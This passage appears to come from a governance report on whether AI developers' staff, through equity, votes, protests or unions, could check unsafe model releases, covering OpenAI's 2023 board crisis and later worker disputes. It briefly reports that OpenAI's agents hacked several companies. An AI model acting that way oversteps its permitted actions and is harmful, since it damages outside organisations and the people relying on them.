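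An employee with $5 million in stock might vote on a shortcut that has a 2% chance of causing an accident. The stock would gain 10% without an accident and lose 50% with one, so the employee's expected gain is $5 million × (0.98 × 0.10 − 0.02 × 0.50), or $440,000. The employee would vote against the shortcut if they valued the personal harm from an accident, apart from the stock loss, at more than $22 million ($440,000 ÷ 0.02).

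| Employee's equity | Expected gain from early release | Personal cost needed to reverse the vote |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $17,600 | $880,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 | $22 million |
| $44 million (the average at Anthropic) | $3.9 million | $194 million |

Under these assumptions, the required cost is always 4.4 times the equity. Two engineers who would each count an accident as a personal loss of $5 million can therefore vote in opposite ways. An engineer with less than about $1.1 million in stock votes to wait, and one who holds more than that votes to release. The view of the engineer with more stock carries more weight under one vote per share than under one vote per person, which favours the typical employee's view.

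A generous shareholder can have a moral reason to want a high share price. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. The pledge cuts E by four-fifths if they place no value on what the charities receive, but it hardly reduces E if they believe the money will save lives.

Beliefs about danger matter as much as wealth. If the employee with $5 million thinks the chance of an accident is 10%, the personal cost needed to reverse the vote falls from $22 million to $2 million. At 1%, it rises to $47 million. Above about 17%, early release loses money on average, so even an employee who cared only about money would vote to wait. Workers who think an accident is unlikely could therefore be a poor safeguard even if none of them owned much stock.

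The threshold also depends on the length of the delay. If waiting a few weeks would cost only 2% of the company's value instead of 10%, the threshold for the same employee would fall to $2.4 million. At Google or Meta, which have large businesses besides AI models, a single release would probably move the share price less in either direction. If g and l were both a tenth as large, the threshold would be a tenth as high.

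### What risk aversion and diversification change

The calculation so far gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained, but most people give large losses more weight. Suppose an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to employees after their wealth has halved, a degree of risk aversion that economists often use in examples. One employee has $5 million in stock and $500,000 elsewhere. Another has sold most of their shares, leaving $1 million in stock and $4.5 million elsewhere. The chance of an accident is still 2% and the gain is still 10%. The table shows the guaranteed sum that each employee would value as much as the early release, before counting any guilt.

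| Employee | Accident halves the share price | Accident makes the stock worthless |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million in stock, ignoring risk aversion | $440,000 | $390,000 |
| $5 million in stock, risk-averse | $328,000 | −$2.4 million |
| $1 million in stock, ignoring risk aversion | $88,000 | $78,000 |
| $1 million in stock, risk-averse | $86,000 | $70,000 |

Risk aversion makes only a modest difference if the company would survive an accident. But if an accident would destroy the company, risk aversion reverses the vote of the employee who has almost all their wealth in its stock. That employee would pay, purely out of self-interest, to prevent the release.

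Selling shares therefore leaves the second employee with less to gain from haste, but also removes the fear of ruin. If the personal cost were, say, $1 million, this employee would favour a release that could destroy the company, while the less diversified colleague would oppose it. Tender offers make staff more cautious about accidents that the company would survive, but can make them less cautious about accidents that would destroy it.

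After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI bought shares from its employees at the same $852 billion valuation as in its previous funding round, so staff who sold lost nothing from the breach. But since OpenAI was the buyer, the price is weak evidence of what an outside investor would have paid, and a breach that killed people might have affected the price much more.

The rules on selling shares also matter, because an employee who can sell between a release and the discovery of its faults keeps the gain and escapes the loss. Anthropic makes this difficult. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the annual results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in a written plan, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale.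 Anthropic says the rule is meant to address insider trading, but it also keeps employees exposed to the consequences of a release they know to be rushed.

### Could different pay make staff more careful?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests tying employees' stock awards to safety. A developer could promise employees a variable number of shares after three years, and deliver more if the company met its safety goals or fewer if accidents happened. One difficulty the note raises is that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over everyone's pay. It suggests giving that job to an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust, since a board that has drifted from its mission should not have it. Another difficulty is that a researcher may contribute to a danger that appears ten years later, and few people would accept a job that made them wait that long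 for their pay.

The model also suggests that making employees forfeit more stock after an accident would do little to change a risk-neutral employee's vote. If the employee lost all $5 million in stock instead of half, the personal cost needed to reverse the vote would fall only from $22 million to $19.5 million, because the chance of any penalty would still be 2%, against a 98% chance of a gain. Cutting the gain from early release to 2% reduced the threshold much more, from $22 million to $2.4 million. Forfeiture would work much better on a risk-averse employee with few other savings, but many of the employees with the most stock have already had a chance to sell some of it.

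The note's other proposal is to issue special bonds and use the money to pay staff and suppliers who care only about profit. The company would not have to repay one type of bond if it met its social goals. Another type would carry low interest but convert into stock if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes. Both depend on lenders who will accept lower returns for the public's benefit, and according to the note, there are probably too few of them.

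Paying staff in cash has become less far-fetched since the note appeared in early 2025, at least for the richest developers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it needs that money for computing, and paying new staff in cash would leave in place the stakes of existing option holders, who had unrealised gains of $119 billion at the end of September.

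### Do stock options keep employees quiet?

The best-known evidence on whether equity affects ordinary employees' willingness to report wrongdoing comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), they used a Stanford database of class-action lawsuits to find companies accused of misreporting their finances in suits filed from 1996 to 2011. They compared the options these companies granted to rank-and-file employees with grants at other companies, and with the same companies' grants in years without violations.

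Fortune (2017) reported that the 663 companies in the sample granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that nobody had accused, and that the rate of grants fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. Companies that no insider reported had granted 78% more options than those that whistleblowers exposed. Call and colleagues concluded that managers have an incentive to buy silence with options, and that companies that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

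The study's data could not show an employee deciding to keep quiet. A fast-growing company may hand out more options and also misstate its accounts without planning to silence anyone. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called its evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and asked for more research.

Other work suggests that the kind of stock matters. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that, in theory, employees who expect to hold their shares for years should want to expose fraud early, before it ruins the company. The same paper cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman that linked unrestricted stock to less whistleblowing, which fits the idea that staff are more careful when they cannot sell quickly. Much of the older research concerns executives, and Holderness et al. (2019) warn in *Rank and file equity compensation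 and earnings management* that those findings may not apply to ordinary employees.

Accounting fraud also differs from an unsafe release. False accounts raise the share price only while they stay secret, so a whistleblower destroys a gain that colleagues already have. An employee who votes for another month of testing gives up a future gain and may prevent a larger loss. A whistleblower also acts alone and risks dismissal, whereas a secret ballot would hide each employee's choice. The study gives some reason to expect equity to make staff less willing to object, but it cannot show how much equity would change a vote.

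### What do AI workers think about the risk?

Surveys of AI researchers find widespread concern, but they do not single out the people who would vote. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers concern AI as a whole over many years, so they cannot be used as p in a vote on one model. Most researchers in the field also work outside the few leading developers and have no stock in them.

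A July 2026 petition, which comes closer to the relevant workforce, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). According to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms*, the signatories worked at nearly a dozen companies and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's Superintelligence Lab. Many of them presumably own a lot of stock, which counts against the idea that equity makes employees indifferent to danger.

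People chose whether to sign the petition, so it can't be treated as a survey. Even if every signatory had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up only about one-eighth of the two companies' combined staff. The rest may have disagreed, been too busy, or never seen it. The petition probably also drew more signatures because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach the week before.

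Signatories also risked little. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the idea (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), so their employees were not defying management. And they were asking for a way to slow the whole industry, which would not put their own company behind its rivals. In the model's terms, a general slowdown removes much of the gain from releasing early, while a vote to delay one company's release leaves that gain to competitors.

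John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the developer Thinking Machines, went further than the petition, urging developers in a comment beside his signature to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Anthropic's stock market filing is more guarded. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. An employee who shared that view could sign the petition and still vote to release the next model on schedule.

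## What did OpenAI's staff do when its board dismissed the chief executive?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The directors gave way within two days. Their staff's threat is probably the closest that employees of a leading AI developer have come to voting on who should run it.

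### OpenAI's structure before the dismissal

In 2019 OpenAI's directors moved its business and employees into a for-profit company that the original nonprofit controlled. Before the dismissal, according to Fried and Reiter, Microsoft held 49% and had committed up to $13 billion, while the nonprofit, the employees and other investors shared the remaining 51% through a holding company. Returns to both employees and investors were capped, and any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit.

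Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote for directors. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and only a minority of them could have a financial interest in the business. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. TIME noted that the directors had no duty to increase profits. Their only obligation was apparently to the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

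The board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, though the staff had not elected them. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever joined the three outsiders in voting to dismiss Altman, which gave them the four votes they needed.

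In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, recorded in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had thought for at least a year about removing Altman. He waited until directors had left and most of the remaining board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

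### The five days

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and told Altman by video call at noon on Friday. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and they gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit the company. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

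Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Employees were already divided before the dismissal over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported from a transcript that at least two employees asked Sutskever at a staff meeting after the announcement whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

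Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The directors briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

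Investors were working to bring Altman back, including Thrive Capital, which was due to lead the planned tender offer. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that they stood by the dismissal. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman "together with colleagues".

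The staff letter began circulating on Monday, November 20. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press, whose report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

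The signatories told the directors that the board was not competent to oversee OpenAI and that the way it had dismissed Altman had damaged the mission. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which they said had assured them there were jobs for everyone. According to Mobile World Live, they also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

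On Wednesday, November 22, the board announced Altman's return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor joined along with the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Microsoft had proposed 13 or 14 directors, but none of its preferred candidates got a seat at first. The tender offer went ahead, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

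### Was safety the reason for the dismissal?

If the directors dismissed Altman to stop an unsafe shortcut, the staff overturned a safety decision. Early press reports suggested this motive. Fortune (2023), citing anonymous sources who had spoken to Bloomberg, described a dispute between Altman and Sutskever over how quickly to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public.

Much more evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial and several people involved in the dismissal testified under oath. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the charity he had helped to fund. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The court therefore never ruled on whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

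Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and described a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley said the directors doubted they could believe what Altman told them. Murati said her issue with Altman was the chaos he created, not safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. A document from September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, supports her account. In it, she complained to Altman about constant panic, shifting priorities and executives who heard of his concerns second-hand.

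Yet one of the alleged lies was about a safety step. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo included the story. Under questioning, he admitted that he had heard it only from Murati, had not asked the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

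Text messages from the weekend also suggest a longer-term fear. Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the directors the staff letter. She replied that it would make no difference, because they did not care if everyone quit and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). This was Murati's account of their views, but she wrote it at the time, after the directors had explained their reasons to her.

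The most likely explanation combines the two motives. Outside directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about a model, so they can't supervise safety if they don't believe him. McCauley connected the two when she testified that the board was losing control of the business just as the safety stakes were about to rise. But the dismissal was a judgement about a person, and it did not stop or postpone any particular release. Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

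All these witnesses had personal interests to defend. Toner and McCauley were justifying their own decision, and Murati and Sutskever now run rival developers. Sutskever also still holds a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

### Why did the staff sign?

One explanation is money, since the dismissal had put the tender offer at risk. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft could have spent nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his team and many of the employees and match their existing pay and stock. Divided among all 770 employees, that is about $32 million each, although the most senior people must have held far more.

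Microsoft's plan complicates this explanation. Employees who expected Microsoft to match their stock could make a believable threat to leave because they would lose little by going, but they also had less financial need for Altman to return to OpenAI. It therefore matters a great deal what staff knew on Monday morning about Microsoft's terms. The letter mentioned jobs, but a promised job is worth much less than a promised job with several million dollars in stock.

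Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. Few people would admit to worrying about that, so his conduct is better evidence than his answer. On the Thursday he voted for a dismissal that endangered his own fortune, which suggests that money did not drive his vote. The vote does not show what motivated him on the Monday.

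The staff may instead have rejected the decision because nobody had properly explained it to them. The directors had a 52-page memo but gave the public only one vague sentence of explanation. Nadella testified that Microsoft never received a clear explanation either, and he called the dismissal "amateurish". Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

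Murati and Sutskever both signed the staff letter, although they knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone. Toner testified that Murati's complaints had contributed substantially to the board's decision, and that Murati showed no interest in telling her team so. Because the people best placed to inform the staff kept quiet, ignorance of the board's reasons could still explain why hundreds of others signed.

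The staff may also have feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that day that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati testified that it was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up otherwise at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

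Campbell's reason shows how the letter could attract people who worried about unsafe shortcuts. It also shows how fear of a collapse could grow, since each new signature made a collapse more likely and gave the next person more reason to sign. This explanation has the most direct testimony behind it, but only a handful of the 747 signatories gave that testimony, most of them more than two years later.

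### Why the signatures are hard to interpret

Employees faced three possible outcomes that weekend: Altman could return, OpenAI could survive under a new chief executive, or it could collapse. Employees who disagreed about Altman could still have signed the staff letter for the same reason, to prevent a collapse.

| Order of preference, best first | Signs once collapse looks likely? | Choice in an early secret ballot |
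|---|---|---|
| Altman returns, new chief executive, collapse | Yes | Altman |
| New chief executive, Altman returns, collapse | Yes | New chief executive |
| New chief executive, collapse, Altman returns | No | New chief executive |

The employee in the middle row thinks the directors were right but signs anyway, because most colleagues seem ready to leave and the only choice left is between Altman's return and the company's collapse. Only the employee in the last row refuses to sign. Toner's remark about the company's destruction puts her close to that position. The letter therefore shows how few people would accept a collapse to be rid of Altman, but not how many wanted him back in the first place.

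Social pressure makes the count even harder to interpret. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, and many repeated the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The letter's first listed signatory had been interim chief executive the day before. By Monday night only 23 people had not signed, and colleagues could easily have worked out who they were. Anyone who refused also risked having Altman as a boss again within days, at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

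OpenAI could learn more about why people signed by looking at when they signed, if it still has those records. If equity was the main motive, employees with a lot of unsold stock should have signed first, and those with little to sell should have signed late or not at all. If people feared a collapse, signatures should have sped up after Microsoft's offer and again as the total grew, regardless of how much stock each person owned. Whole teams signing within minutes of their manager would suggest pressure. The final total isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the 23 people who didn't sign are too few to compare with those who did.

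To test whether the lack of reasons mattered, a researcher would need to compare employees who had heard the evidence against Altman with employees who had not. Comparing the signatures with an anonymous poll taken on the Monday would have been the best way to measure social pressure.

### What would formal votes have changed?

Altman later said that the board had the legal power to dismiss him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work", California Insider reported. He called this a governance failure. The staff, by contrast, had no legal power but a great deal of informal control.

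If the staff had elected every director, they could have replaced the board by an ordinary vote, without threatening to resign and without Microsoft's offer of jobs. Knowing this, the directors would probably have explained their reasons to the staff before dismissing Altman, or left him in place.

The dismissal passed with four votes out of six, the minimum needed, so a single staff-elected director in one of those four seats could have blocked it. That director would also have read the memo, and it is hard to say how they would have voted. Sutskever, an employee who knew all the evidence, voted for the dismissal and then changed sides within three days, after his colleagues rebelled. A director who needed those colleagues' votes at the next election would have felt even more pressure to side with them.

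Altman would probably also have won a secret ballot on the Monday. Defeating him would have taken 386 of 770 votes. Even if all 23 people who had not signed opposed him, 363 signatories, almost half, would have had to vote against what they had signed. Secrecy would have protected voters from colleagues and from Altman, but it would not have removed the risk that the company would collapse. The middle employee in the table would still have voted for Altman if they expected others to leave.

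The result of a secret ballot on the Friday, before Microsoft made its offer and after staff had read the evidence, would have been much harder to predict. The median employee could then have voted for a new chief executive without expecting the company to collapse. An open vote that day would have revealed who opposed Altman, including people who would have to keep working for him if he won. One vote per share would have given more influence to long-serving employees, who had the most to lose if the tender offer was cancelled.

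All of these votes would have been about who should run OpenAI. An employee could want Altman back and also want the next model tested for longer, so 747 signatures for Altman are weak evidence of how the same people would have voted on a release. The staff also had powerful allies. OpenAI's executives helped to organise the letter, and Microsoft, its largest investor, wanted the same result and offered the staff jobs. According to California Insider, Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were planning to quit en masse. The offer also made quitting easier. Employees who tried to stop a profitable release would probably face opposition from management and investors, and could not count on Microsoft to hire them all.

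The episode is therefore good evidence that staff and investors together can defeat a nonprofit board, and that staff will not automatically side with directors who believe they are protecting the mission. It does not show whether staff could defeat investors. OpenAI also had 770 employees at the time and has since grown to several thousand.

The letter gave the staff no lasting say in how OpenAI was run. Campbell testified that she was worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI closed her team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It also closed the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Employees had no vote on either closure, and Campbell left the company.

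## What have AI workers achieved without votes?

In 2023, OpenAI's staff had the support of Microsoft and OpenAI's own executives. Employees who oppose their managers have had less success, and the results have depended largely on what they asked for. Since 2018 they have persuaded Google to leave a military project and won more freedom to criticise their employers. No publicly known staff protest has stopped a leading developer from releasing a model. But the public record may understate employees' influence, because objections that persuade a manager in a meeting rarely become news.

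### Protests over military use

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and pledged not to make AI weapons or certain surveillance tools. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, which later dropped the pledge. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the American military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

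Later protests at Google achieved less. Some employees objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military. Google dismissed 28 protesters in 2024, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). In spring 2026, more than 600 employees opposed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's models for classified work, but Google signed it anyway. The contract permits "any lawful use" and gives Google no veto over how the government uses the technology, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

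Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, then turned to trade unions. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Among DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed the campaign. Fortune (2026) pointed out that DeepMind had not held a vote among all its staff, so the figure is little evidence of support beyond the union's members.

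In May, DeepMind refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A union official later complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", but DeepMind says it acted in good faith. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles such disputes, to order a ballot whose result would bind the company, according to WIRED's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by December 1 the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 employees.

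Winning the ballot might not get the staff what they want. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also describes British law as limiting unions to matters such as working conditions. Google could agree to discuss more than the law requires but has shown no sign of wanting to.

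### Freedom to criticise the company

Protests over what employees may say have been more successful, even when few people took part. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million of vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

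That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements kept them silent, and that whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes but not those who report unregulated dangers. They asked developers to drop non-disparagement terms, create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. California has since required the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel, though only within the company.

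Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). At the time, researchers' employment contracts still barred them for life from criticising the company. Liguori published hers. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now intends to amend the clause, including for people who have already signed it. The military contracts remain in force.

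Liguori found no equally restrictive clause at any other leading developer. If that is right, OpenAI's concession has lasted more than two years. Such concessions are easy for a company, which loses no revenue by dropping a clause and looks secretive if it defends one. Delaying a model could lose it customers, so success on contract terms is weak evidence that staff could get a model tested for longer before release.

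### Protests about safety and control

Former OpenAI employees helped to win a larger concession in 2025, when OpenAI was planning to free its business from nonprofit control. Twelve former employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief against the plan, and some former staff joined an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, which it still has. The attorneys general had legal powers over the restructuring, so they probably influenced the decision more than the former employees, who had no labour left to withhold.

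*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition on pacing AI development, drew far more support, including signatures from 394 OpenAI employees, at most about a tenth of the company's staff. But it does not commit any developer to longer testing, so OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without delaying anything.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, argues that this resignation differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic agreed in public. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads research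 on keeping AI's behaviour in line with human intentions. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman announced that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. This is the closest any of these protests came to changing how a developer tests its models. Coxon can take only part of the credit, because OpenAI's agents had hacked several companies that summer and Anthropic had already made the same promise.

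About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. Korbak says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason, but only verbally. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, and she says she reported the mistake within minutes.

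The open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, asked the company to keep its promise to the outside evaluators, avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI did not rehire the three, but KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

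A dispute in January had concerned a release more directly. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company cited an unrelated misconduct allegation, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in this position can prove retaliation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right in either case, and most colleagues probably can't either. An employee deciding whether to object to the next release has to consider that the dismissed staff may be telling the truth.

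### When does informal power work?

AI workers' influence is usually attributed to their scarce skills. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, quotes an expert's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The essay puts standout researchers' pay at $5 million a year or more and argues that losing such people could ruin a laboratory. It also says that there may be no single employee who can stop a release, because executives control the computing budget and can usually replace someone who resigns.

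Scarcity matters most when many people are prepared to leave together, as at OpenAI in 2023, and it matters more before a model is trained than after. Researchers who refuse to build a weapons system can delay the project for months. Once a model is finished, a much smaller group can release it, and the objectors have already done the work the company needed. DeepMind staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models. Such a strike would affect the next model more than the one awaiting release, though Liguori argues that products like Gemini also need constant maintenance.

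Public attention can make up for having few workers involved. Kokotajlo and Liguori each had a document that a journalist could print and a reader could understand in a minute. A dispute about whether a cyberattack test needs two more weeks is harder to explain, and the results that would settle it are usually confidential.

Employees can resign more easily when rivals are ready to hire them, but resigning puts little pressure on a company whose rivals behave the same way. Seven AI companies, not including Anthropic, signed Pentagon agreements in the spring of 2026, so a Google engineer who objected had fewer places to go. An employee who wants longer testing has a similar problem if every developer is in a hurry. Coxon left the industry instead of joining another developer.

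The Maven victory is a poor guide to safety disputes. Maven was a small contract by Google's standards, its purpose was easy to describe, and giving it up had little effect on the value of employees' stock. Delaying a leading model could cost employees money, and unlike a drone contract, the model is something most of them want released eventually.

Contributors to the forum discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* raised further problems with unions. One expected AI workers' unions to defend their members' interests even against the public's, as fossil fuel unions do, and so to favour selling AI aggressively. Another, who had spoken to employees at major laboratories, thought they worried less about safety than their managers did. A third expected workers without stock options to be more careful, but feared that a cautious union at one company would let a rival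 go first. This contributor suggested an association across companies that would campaign only on safety. The 2026 petition also drew support across companies, but it created no organisation that could bargain or call a strike.

### Does automation weaken the staff?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. Steinhorn spoke to DeepMind employees who want a union before the company can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

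Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally productive researchers and 100 of them threaten to resign. If nobody can replace them, the company would lose 10% of its research. If AI agents can do four-fifths of their work, it would lose only 2%, and management would have much less reason to give way. But if each researcher directs agents doing the work of five people, and nobody else can direct those agents well, the company would lose as much work from the same 100 resignations as it would have lost from 500 before. Automation therefore gives researchers more leverage when the agents' work depends on their judgement, and less when agents can do their tasks alone.

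Hiring suggests that AI developers still depend heavily on their staff. Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, even as AI took over more of the coding. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has made no layoffs in years and that it worries about people leaving. But growth can also weaken a small group's bargaining power. Fifty determined safety researchers made up about 5% of Anthropic's workforce in 2024 and would make up less than 1% now.

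If agents eventually replace most researchers, strikes and mass resignations will lose their force. A legal vote would not weaken in the same way, because it does not depend on how useful the voter is, so employees have a reason to ask for votes while they can still bargain for them. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff had become interested in organising, partly out of concern that the company's governance would centralise power. But automation would also shrink the electorate. At a developer with 50 employees left, worker voting control would let 50 people control a very powerful technology, and many of them would probably be rich and chosen by management.

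### What whistleblower law adds

In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53, the main American law written for AI whistleblowers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its strongest protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who notices a fault while working on something else may not.

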